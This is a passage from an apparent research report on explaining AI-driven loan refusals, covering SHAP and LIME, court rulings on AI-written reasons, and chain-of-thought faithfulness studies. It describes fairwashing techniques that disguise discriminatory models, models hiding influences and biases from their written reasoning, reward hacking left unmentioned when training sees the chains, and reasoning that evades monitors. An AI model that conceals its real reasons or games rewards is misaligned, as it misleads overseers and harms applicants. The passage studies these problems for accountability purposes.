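The most important ruling so far concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds scholarship and culture. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, had given ChatGPT descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They also asked for a short explanation. For a study of the plastics industry's influence on city policy, ChatGPT's whole analysis was "#DEI".

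The grantees received a different reason from the ChatGPT rationales, which emerged in the litigation. The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* quotes a letter telling one organisation that the NEH was "repurposing its funding allocations" to further the president's agenda. CBS News reports that DOGE staff acknowledged they hadn't examined any applications or underlying materials.

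In May 2026, Judge McMahon ruled for the grantees in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" (quoted in SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*) and treated its classifications and rationales as the government's own. She found no evidence that DOGE staff had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense.

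McMahon also doubted that the rationales were genuine. She wrote that it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them (quoted in Techdirt, 2026). The government was still responsible for those reasons because its staff had adopted them. A lender that sends out reasons invented by a model could expect little sympathy for blaming the model.

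The judgment doesn't establish when an AI-written statement of reasons is adequate. The grantees had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary, and courts normally examine an agency's reasoning under that claim. But McMahon based her ruling on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority, so she didn't need to decide whether the rationales correctly described what had led ChatGPT to classify each grant.

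Ascher calls the exchange with ChatGPT a rare smoking gun, because one rationale for cancelling a grant was that the book "explores a Black-led project". If DOGE had asked only for a yes or no, that rationale would not exist. The grantees would still have had the prompt and could have rerun it on the descriptions with the references to race removed, but only with access to the same model.

Courts elsewhere have dealt with AI in the reasons of judges and arbitrators. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling about an autistic child's medical fees in which the judge had included answers from ChatGPT. It found no breach of due process because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting the tool. In South Africa, an employment dispute commissioner cited a nonexistent judgment when he let six former Post Office workers pursue dismissal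 claims. Broughton (2026) reports in *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination* that the Labour Court criticised him for apparently using AI without checking it. However, the court declared his ruling void because the Post Office's insolvency protections barred the claims, not because of the fake citation.

Quebec's courts have since adopted guidelines that allow judges to use generative AI to correct or rephrase text they have already written, but not to analyse evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). None of the decisions discussed here involved latent reasoning, and no court appears to have ruled on an explanation reconstructed from it.

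## Explanation tools and interpretable models for scoring: what tests show

Most explanation tools automatically change facts in an application, rerun the model and record how the score changes, so they don't depend on written reasoning. But most of the published tests used models that turn a table of numbers into a score, and their results may not carry over to a language model that reads payslips.

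### How the tools work

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, uses a simple formula to approximate a complicated model near one applicant:

1. It creates many altered versions of the application, for example with a debt ratio of 45% or a credit history of four years.
2. It runs the model on each version.
3. It gives more weight to the versions that most resemble the original.
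4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the factors, to the model's scores. The weights in that formula are the explanation.

Shapley-value attribution, which the Wells Fargo procedure uses, compares the applicant with a baseline and divides the difference in score among the factors. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the standard formula for the share of factor j:

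φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

There are n factors, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out j. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. The second bracket is the change in the score when j also switches to the applicant's value. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before j does. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

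An exact calculation for n inputs needs 2ⁿ runs of the model for each baseline. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts the inputs into six blocks, which reduces this to 64 runs. If a lender repeated each run 20 times because a language model's answers varied, it would need 1,280 runs to explain one refusal. With hundreds of separate inputs, an exact answer would take too many runs, so SHAP, the most popular software for the purpose, estimates it.

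Counterfactual search looks for a small change that would have led to approval. Someone has to define "small" and rule out impossible changes, such as a credit history that gets longer overnight.

### One refusal, several accurate explanations

A hypothetical model refuses a loan only if the debt ratio exceeds 43% and the credit history is under five years. The applicant has a ratio of 47% and a history of three years. The baseline is someone with a ratio of 30% and a ten-year history, whom the model approves. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. Shapley attribution switches the two factors from the baseline values to the applicant's in both possible orders.

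| Order | Effect of the debt ratio | Effect of the credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio switches first | 0 | 1 |
| History switches first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

The model refuses only when both factors are bad, so only the second switch changes the decision, and each factor gets half the blame. If the baseline is instead someone with a ratio of 47% and a ten-year history, the ratio stays the same, and credit history gets all the blame.

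Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, but here that can produce two different explanations. A person with a ratio of 43% and a three-year history only just qualifies, and so does a person with a ratio of 47% and a five-year history. Comparing the applicant with the first person attributes the refusal entirely to the ratio, while using the second attributes it entirely to the history.

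LIME's result depends on how widely it samples around the applicant. If it samples only ratios between 44% and 50% and histories between two and four years, the model refuses every version, and both factors get a weight of zero. A wider sample would include some approvals and give both factors some weight. A counterfactual search could report that a ratio of 43% would have led to approval, or that a five-year history would have. Which of these is the smaller change depends on how the lender compares four percentage points with two years.

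All these results are true of the model, yet one would lead to a letter about debt, another to a letter about credit history and a third to a letter about both. A US lender should probably name both, since the refusal depended on each of them and Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to omit a principal reason. Naming two factors is easy, but when a model uses hundreds, the lender has to leave most of them out. Its choice of baseline helps determine which ones, as it does under Regulation B's own two methods. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* warns that shares that add up exactly account for the chosen comparison but don't show that the lender chose the right one.

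### The FinRegLab and Stanford comparison

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers on the most detailed public test of these tools in lending. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues used credit bureau records of people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012 to train four models. The two simple models, a small neural network and a logistic regression (which adds up weighted factors much as a scorecard does), had 44 inputs each. The two complex models, a larger neural network and a collection of decision trees, had 652 each.

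The researchers picked 3,000 applicants to whom the tree model gave a default risk above 10%, and treated them as refused. Nine tools, five from technology companies and four open-source, then named four factors behind each refusal. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested the tools in two indirect ways:

- **Similar applicants.** They looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named factors. If those factors really explained the refusal, the model should have refused the second person too.
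- **Changed factors.** They altered the four factors, in the applicant's favour where possible, and checked how far the predicted risk fell and whether the model now approved the loan.

| Tool | Complex models: similar applicants approved (lower is better) | Complex models: approved after the change (higher is better) | Logistic regression: similar applicants approved | Logistic regression: approved after the change |
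|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, naming the factors that raised risk most | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Four factors chosen at random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, the four SHAP tools in the first row did far better than random choice, and LIME did only slightly better than chance. Two other SHAP tools ranked factors by the size of their effect, whether it helped or hurt the applicant, so they could list a helpful factor as a reason for refusal. With those tools, the model approved 15% and 24% of the similar applicants. Knowing only that a lender uses SHAP is therefore not enough to judge its letters.

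Douglas argues that post-hoc explanations become less reliable as models become more complex. These figures support this claim for LIME but not for the best SHAP tools, which did better on the complex models than on the logistic regression in both tests.

For the logistic regression, the best SHAP tools beat LIME on the similar-applicants test, but LIME beat them on the changed-factors test. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict between tests was possible, and here it occurred on real credit data. A lender could have defended either tool by choosing the test that favoured it.

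Even with the best tools, 87% of the applicants scored by complex models would still have been refused after a change in the four factors the tools named. The tools may have named the right factors, but a model with 652 inputs spreads its weight over many related ones, so changing only four seldom moves the score far. Blattner and colleagues found that the named factors made more sense as representatives of groups of factors that move together.

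The researchers also asked companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. Some companies used trial and error, and others used automated counterfactual search. For the complex models, the proposed changes often reversed the refusal only if they were very numerous or impractically large. An improvement in one area could also cause a setback in another. For example, someone who pays off a credit card with a personal loan may gain much less than the search predicts.

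The researchers couldn't test the last step, in which a lender turns technical factors into the wording of a letter, because the credit bureau withheld the names of some inputs. They could compare tools with one another and with random choice, but couldn't measure how often a tool was right. They also didn't test any language models.

### When tools name different factors

Two tools can list different factors for the same refusal by the same model. Blattner and colleagues counted how many of the four listed factors each pair of tools had in common. On the complex models, pairs of the best SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 factors, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. On the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 and 1.1.

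Some of this disagreement would disappear in a lender's letter. One tool might name mortgage payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but a lender would describe both as mortgage delinquency. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 descriptive groups, the best SHAP tools' agreement on the complex models rose from 1.8 to 2.3 factors. With four groups, based on the type of loan, it rose to 3.1.

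Agreement between tools on broad groups of factors means very little. On the logistic regression, the LIME tools agreed on 3.6 of the four broad groups, more than the best SHAP tools did, even though they agreed on fewer individual factors. Broad groups also make letters vague, since "credit card" doesn't explain why an applicant was refused. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* describes the same trade-off within its six blocks. If the block for revolving credit counts against an applicant, the lender still doesn't know whether the cause was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

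*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models that predicted credit card defaults in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors kept similar ranks across models, but the ranks of those in between varied considerably. The paper advises caution about citing an unstable factor in an adverse action notice, even if it ranks near the top.

That advice is sensible, but a change in rank between models isn't necessarily an error. A refusal letter has to describe the model that refused the applicant, and two models can use the same information in different ways. Because the ranking can change, a lender can't reuse explanations after retraining its model. An applicant who reapplies with the same finances might receive a different third reason, and both letters could be accurate.

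The way a developer records data can affect an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of converting exact numbers, such as ages, into bands. In one comparison, the typical change in attribution was 0.0199 for SHAP and 0.0072 for LIME on a common scale. LIME's results also vary by chance from run to run, and some of its shifts were too small to distinguish from that noise, so it wasn't clearly the more stable tool. SHAP's attributions added up almost perfectly in all 3,240 explanations, but the method guarantees this, so it isn't evidence of stability.

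### Biased models with innocent explanations

By 2020, researchers had shown that a dishonest developer could build a discriminatory model and still produce innocent-looking explanations for it. Popoola and Sheppard survey this work. One method exploits how LIME and SHAP query the model with invented applications, some of which combine values no real person would have. The developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but relies on harmless factors whenever an application looks invented. Another method, called fairwashing, leaves the discriminatory model unchanged and presents a substitute model that imitates it while appearing fair.

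An auditor can make the first trick harder by using data from real people. FinRegLab's test of similar applicants, for instance, relies on how the model treated actual applications, so the model has no artificial inputs to detect.

Most lenders don't want to deceive anyone, but the same problem can arise by accident with language models. Suppose a lender changes the ratio on the application form from 47% to 42% but leaves the payslips as they were. The documents now contradict each other, and the model may react to that instead of to the lower ratio. A fair rerun has to change every document that bears on the ratio, which is harder than changing one cell in a table.

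Several impossibility results suggest that some of these weaknesses are permanent, though people sometimes overstate the results. Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that a developer can replace one model with another that behaves identically on the available data but has very different explanations. Their proof concerned methods that measure the effect of tiny changes in the input, and they also proposed a defence. Popoola and Sheppard describe the result too broadly, as proof that no post-hoc method built on axioms can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones.

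A 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is more relevant to credit. They proved that for reasonably flexible models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than guessing at some questions about how a model would respond to a change. The two-condition rule shows how this can happen. With a baseline of 30% and ten years, the debt ratio gets half the blame, but lowering it from 47% to 45% would change nothing. The theorem proves only that such methods can fail, and the best SHAP tools in the FinRegLab study clearly beat random choice. Bilodeau and colleagues suggested deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out.

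Popoola and Sheppard make the broader claim that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria. They argue that this is a question about cause and effect, which observed data can't answer without further assumptions. A lender that can rerun its model isn't limited to observed data, but it would still have to assume, for example, where an applicant would live if they belonged to a different ethnic group. A refusal letter requires less, because the lender only has to find out which facts about this applicant moved this model's score.

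### How well the research fits the law

Developers have produced explanation tools much faster than anyone has tested them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI, of which only 5% focused on evaluating the methods in any depth. Most evaluations are automatic and involve no people, so they don't show whether a refused applicant would understand the explanation.

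Researchers have also begun to compare the tools with legal requirements. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), which has a lawyer among its authors, translates the Act's requirements into three properties (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and records whether each is mandatory, desirable or unspecified. It then ranks explanation methods by how well they provide these properties. Such a ranking can help a lender choose a tool, but it can't show that a particular letter is correct. The FinRegLab results differed greatly between versions of SHAP that such a ranking would put in the same place.

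Legal and technical researchers compared the GDPR, product liability law and the duties of people who manage others' affairs. They found that each requires explanations with different properties, and that existing tools didn't fully satisfy any of them. The tools fell short mainly on correctness and on estimating how confident users should be in an explanation.

Without confidence estimates, the list of reasons looks the same whether the tool ranks recent enquiries just ahead of credit history or far ahead of it. A lender could check how stable the list is by repeating the explanation with several reasonable baselines and seeing which factors remain. None of the credit laws described so far expressly requires this, but it would be good evidence that the lender had tried to get the reasons right.

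*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal scholars expect from explanation methods under the GDPR, treats comprehensibility as a condition for a valid explanation. By that standard, a lender's explanation could pass every technical test of faithfulness and still fail to comply if it is incomprehensible.

### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

A lender could avoid most of these problems with an interpretable model, as Rudin recommends, if it didn't lose too much accuracy. Blattner and colleagues measured how often each model assigned a higher risk to a borrower who defaulted than to one who didn't. The collection of decision trees did so 87.1% of the time, the larger neural network 86.0%, the logistic regression 82.0% and the small neural network 80.2%.

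A gap of five percentage points between the trees and the logistic regression matters to a lender with hundreds of thousands of applicants. It also matters to applicants, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid. But the logistic regression had 44 inputs and the trees had 652, so some of the gap may come from the regression having less information rather than from its simpler form. The small neural network did worse than the logistic regression with the same inputs, so complexity didn't guarantee accuracy.

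Four of the technology companies built six more models from the same data. One used 20 inputs and a proprietary method that the company designed for transparency. The study anonymizes the companies' scores, but the lowest of the six was 84.4%, so the 20-input model was at most 2.7 points behind the trees. An outsider can't tell whether a person could follow its whole calculation.

Other comparisons also found small gaps. In the 2026 comparison discussed earlier, the black box and the interpretable model were 1.7 points apart on the same measure. In 2018, Rudin and colleagues entered a contest set by the credit scoring company FICO with an interpretable model that matched the accuracy of neural networks. A carefully built interpretable model therefore probably loses between zero and three points on ordinary credit data. US and EU credit laws largely let the lender decide whether that loss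 is acceptable, which is a judgement about business and fairness.

An interpretable model doesn't remove every difficulty. The rule that refuses people with a ratio above 43% and a history under five years is fully interpretable, yet it still produced several different attributions. The lender can show exactly what the model did by quoting the rule, but still has to decide how to list the reasons.

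### Letting a language model extract the facts

A lender that decides by scorecard can still use a language model to read the applicant's documents and fill in a fixed set of fields, such as monthly income, monthly debt payments and length of credit history. Public tests of this design in real lending are hard to find, so the case for it rests mainly on argument.

The argument is fairly strong, because the lender can check each field against a document. If the payslip confirms an income of $4,000, the lender doesn't need to know how the model found the figure. The lender can't check a refusal this way, so it needs attribution tools to explain one.

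However, the extraction may involve latent reasoning, which could include the judgement that decides the case. Suppose the applicant pays $1,880 a month towards debts and earns $4,000 in basic pay plus about $500 in overtime. The debt ratio is 47% without the overtime and about 42% with it, and the lender's limit is 43%. If the model leaves out the overtime because of an unwritten assessment that the overtime won't last, it has effectively refused the loan.

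The lender can reduce this risk by moving such judgements out of the model. The model would report basic pay and overtime separately for each month, and a written rule would specify when overtime counts, for example if it appears on at least ten of the last twelve payslips. For the same reason, the fields should contain only facts a person could check. A field for "employment stability" would feed a judgement by the model into the scorecard as if it were a fact.

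Each field also needs testing. The lender can require the model to give the page and line where it found a figure, and ordinary software can confirm that the figure is there. This check catches invented numbers but not omissions, such as a second job shown on a payslip that the model ignored. To find those, staff would have to enter a random sample of files by hand and compare their entries with the model's. The lender could also change the names and addresses on some files and check that the extracted figures stay the same.

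The design suits payslips and bank statements better than documents that need interpretation, such as a business plan or a letter explaining a missed payment. When an application includes documents like these, a loan officer could decide it with the model's help. Douglas suggests that powerful but opaque models could prompt staff to consider further factors, or show them how they and their colleagues decided similar cases.

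## Whether a language model's latent reasoning can be put into words

Attribution tools link a loan refusal to facts in the application but don't describe what the model did with them. A lender that wants a description in words could read the model's chain of thought, if there is one, ask the model afterwards why it refused the loan, or try to translate its internal states. Researchers have tested all three, but mostly on exam questions and with conventional models.

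### Hints that models use and don't mention

Researchers test a chain of thought by adding a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, then checking whether it does and whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Some prompts began with worked examples whose correct answer was always option (A), and others included the user's guess. These cues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36%. They read 426 explanations of answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue, while the rest defended the answer on its merits.

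Those models wrote out their steps only because the prompt told them to. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason in writing in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Their test had four steps:

1. They gave the model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They gave it the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata.
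3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They checked whether the chain acknowledged the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both acknowledged it less often on harder questions. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they omitted the hint, so a lender can't assume that a long, detailed one is complete.

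These figures don't mean that three-quarters of refusal letters based on a chain would be wrong, because Chen and colleagues counted only cases where a hint had changed the answer. A hint is an odd thing to cite as a reason. A model that relied on a debt ratio of 47% would probably write it down, since that is an obvious reason to refuse a loan. A lender should be more worried that the model might cite the ratio when something else tipped the decision.

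### Hidden factors in loan and hiring decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, and a set of university applications. Another language model read a sample of 30 inputs for each task and suggested attributes that might matter. It then wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised the attribute and one that removed or reduced it.

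An attribute qualified as a hidden bias if it made a statistically significant difference to the decisions and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the two versions got different results. Merely repeating the attribute from the application didn't count as citing it. "Bias" here means any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair.

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other, but did not mention religion as a factor in either decision. It discussed the debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

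| Task | Attribute | Model | Change in approvals or interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.7 percentage points |
| Hiring | Signs that the candidate is a woman | Gemma 3 27B | +5.0 |
| Hiring | Signs that the candidate is Black | QwQ-32B | +5.1 |
| Hiring | Ability to speak Spanish | QwQ-32B | +4.0 |

Religion accounted for about 90 extra approvals in 2,500 applications, and Claude cited it in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. A letter based on one of the chains that didn't mention religion would cite a real debt ratio but omit a factor that US credit law forbids lenders to use.

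The results are less bleak than the example. When Arcuschin and colleagues didn't count an attribute as a hidden bias for a model, it was usually because the model had openly cited it. Some applications included unlikely combinations, such as a Hispanic name with a Hindu affiliation. Each model also decided each version only once, so the decisions in any single pair might have differed by chance. The method can show that religion affects a lender's decisions overall, but showing that it affected one applicant's decision would take repeated runs.

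An earlier study of hiring, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked in bare tests but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12%, and the chains of thought showed no sign of this bias.

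### Chains in current models

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test of a newer model. A second model, the monitor, reads Astra's chain of thought and judges whether an inserted detail influenced the answer. The score combines how often the monitor spots a real influence with how often it correctly finds none.

Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most chain-of-thought lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains that omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. Some of Astra's chains were empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote more, the gap largely closed. These results come from ordinary conditions, in which nobody encouraged the model to hide anything.

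The gap remained in a test that used health questions and a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale. Surprisingly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. A lender that had both the reasoning and the final answer shouldn't assume that the reasoning is more candid.

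Current models can also do more than earlier ones without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested models on mathematics problems without letting them show any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take up to about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

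The 40-minute figure comes from mathematics problems, so it doesn't translate directly to loan files. But comparing three numbers with a lender's criteria was already easy, and this result suggests that a self-employed applicant's complicated accounts may soon be within reach, if they aren't already. OpenAI says it has no plans to let customers switch off Astra's written reasoning, but that doesn't guarantee a useful chain, because some are very short.

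Besides unwritten reasoning, the November 2026 study by Pachocki and colleagues examined models' growing ability to follow instructions about what their chains contain. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both strengthen it. The researchers call this ability an imperfect proxy, but they expect chains to become less informative as models improve. The UK institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their chains, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, which is far longer than a chain about a loan would be.

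An honest lender might prompt a model not to consider an applicant's postcode. If the chain of thought then never mentions the postcode, the model may have ignored it, or may have used it without writing about it.

Looping could make chains of thought less informative even if they look the same. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two of ByteDance's Ouro models with four and eight passes through their layers. On most tasks the models wrote about as much text either way. How well a monitor could read the chains still changed on some tasks, and neither chain length nor task success explained the changes. So a lender that lets its model loop more might not notice any difference in the text.

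Even a model that has to write out its reasoning may omit the decisive factor. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions of influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions of process (what steps it took). A model might need to write down the calculations behind a 47% ratio but write nothing about the sentence on religion that decided the outcome. Regulation B mainly concerns influence, while the GDPR's "procedure and principles" arguably cover both. A chain of thought with accurate calculations could therefore be useful under European law without supplying the principal reasons that an American letter must state.

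### Whether training can make chains more reliable

Developers can make a model's chains of thought worse by rewarding how they look. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run in which the training process could see the model's written reasoning. Over that run, the share of cases in which the model engaged in reward hacking without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. In a comparable run where the process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

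This supports the warning by Korbak and colleagues that pressure on chains of thought may make them less truthful. A lender could create the same pressure by accident if it trained its model on ratings from compliance staff who mark down any chain that mentions a risky factor. The training might remove the mentions without changing the decisions.

Training can also make a model's chains of thought more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an additional training stage that rewards chains for carrying information about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose chains had become less informative for different reasons, and all three improved. The method needs no monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one.

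The reward doesn't quite suit legal purposes, because a chain that ends "the debt ratio is too high, so refuse" gives a lot of information about the refusal even if something else caused it. Bakker and Anwar also found that chains became more relevant to the final answer, which is closer to what a lender needs, but they didn't test loan decisions.

Many lenders will never see the full chain. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI still gives customers only summaries and a count of the tokens used. Anthropic can return the full text or a summary, though some of its newest models omit both by default. A second model writes each summary from a chain that may already be incomplete.

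### Asking the model afterwards

If there is no chain of thought, the simplest approach is to ask the model why it refused the application. Its answer will usually be fluent, but it can be very different from the computation the model performed. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using the sum 36 + 59.

Researchers traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku affected which others, and changed some of those features to confirm the effects. When the model added 36 and 59, it worked along parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out that the last digit was 5, since 6 and 9 make 15. Combining the results gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

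The likely explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many descriptions of carrying the 1 but none of the model's own internal paths. The text also contains many descriptions of why lenders refuse loans. A model asked about the hypothetical refusal would therefore probably mention the 47% ratio whether or not it affected the decision, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers relied on common assumptions.

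Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats, holidays and loans according to hidden weights on each attribute. Because the researchers had set the weights, they could check the models' accounts against the truth, which is rarely possible. The models reported the weights with some accuracy, and further training improved their reports.

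The loans in that study were products for a borrower to choose from, not applications to refuse. The models also applied the same preferences to every choice of the same type, and they reported those general preferences rather than the reasons for a single choice. A refused applicant needs to know what happened in one case, where the model may have reacted to an unusual combination of facts. A lender could still use the method by training a copy of its model on a known lending rule, asking the copy for reasons, and counting how often they match the rule. A high match rate would show that the model can report rules of this kind, though the original model might still misreport its own.

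The quality of an explanation also depends on how the lender asks for it. If the lender asks after the refusal in the same conversation, the model can draw on internal states that it computed while reading the application. A different model that receives only the application and the decision lacks access to those states, so it can only make an informed guess about why somebody might refuse the loan.

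### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. To look for the idea of unstable income, for example, a lender would collect the states the model produces as it reads files that staff have already labelled "stable" or "unstable". In the simplest version, the probe then finds weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

gives the probability that a state h belongs to the "unstable" group. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The lender then checks the probe on files it hasn't used for training.

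A probe may be highly accurate on new files because it learned the task itself instead of finding something in the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict labels they had assigned to words at random (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). If a probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

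A probe that passes this check still shows only that the model's states contain the information. If an application gives the applicant's age, the states will probably contain the age, whether or not it affected the refusal. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change the states and see whether the decision changes.

Karvonen and Marks found directions in the internal states of open models that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models assessed job candidates. The gap in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%, which shows that the directions affected the models' assessments. This is the published test of internal states that comes closest to the decisions employment law covers.

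A lender could use the same technique on one refusal. If neutralising the direction for "unstable income" turns the refusal into an approval, the model's assessment of income probably contributed. That would be useful under a rule like the one in Colorado's first draft, which also covered inferences. But the direction may carry other information, such as the applicant's age. Probes also find only what someone thought to look for, so they can't produce a complete list of reasons.

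### Decoding latent steps into words

Researchers can decode a model's intermediate states without first choosing which concepts to look for. The simplest method, the logit lens, takes an intermediate state and applies the step that normally turns the last state into probabilities for the next token. This produces a ranked list of words.

Decoding latent steps into words works well for some arithmetic. In one problem given to Coconut, someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. When decoded, a latent step had "180" and "9" among its top candidates. Either could be the first step towards the answer, 540, since 3 × 60 = 180 and 3 × 3 = 9. The model seemed to be keeping both routes open. A latent state behind a loan refusal might combine "too much debt" and "too little history" before the model had settled on either, and a letter that named only one would misdescribe that state.

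CODI, which trains its latent states against a written solution, is easier to check. Its designers looked for the written solution's intermediate results among the top five words decoded from the latent steps. The share of problems where they found them fell as the reasoning grew longer, from 97.1% with one step to 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. Nobody could calculate the same percentage for a loan refusal, because it doesn't have correct intermediate results to compare with, as arithmetic does.

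Looped models have proved harder to read. *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (Lu et al., 2025) applied the logit lens and a similar tool to the looped model built by Geiping and colleagues. It tracked the ranks of intermediate and final answers through the loop on arithmetic problems and found little evidence of readable steps. The readable content also depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. If two reasonable methods decode the same state into different words, a lender has no obvious basis for putting either version in a letter.

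Newer tools produce whole sentences. In May 2026 Anthropic published a technique called natural language autoencoders, which converts internal states directly into plain English, according to Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026), an article written by a language model. Sentences are more useful in a refusal letter than a list of words, but a decoder trained to write fluent English may add a connection, such as "because", that the internal state doesn't contain.

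### The J-lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a more careful version of the logit lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents it as a way to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last one. The J-lens corrects for the differences. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the state there would alter the model's final states at the same point in the text and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, and then calculated

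lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the model's table for turning a final state into a score for each token, norm adjusts the scale, and softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest shares are those that the state h would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though neither word appeared in the copied text.

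#### Checking that the words matter

The researchers tested the lens by changing what it found in the model's state. When they told the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. They then replaced the soccer component of the state with a rugby component of equal size, and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this moved the new word into the model's top five candidates in 88% of trials.

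They also split the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens could detect and the rest. The detectable part contained only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it changed the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. In a related test, they inserted a concept, such as lightning, while the model read a prompt, then asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. It named the right concept in most trials.

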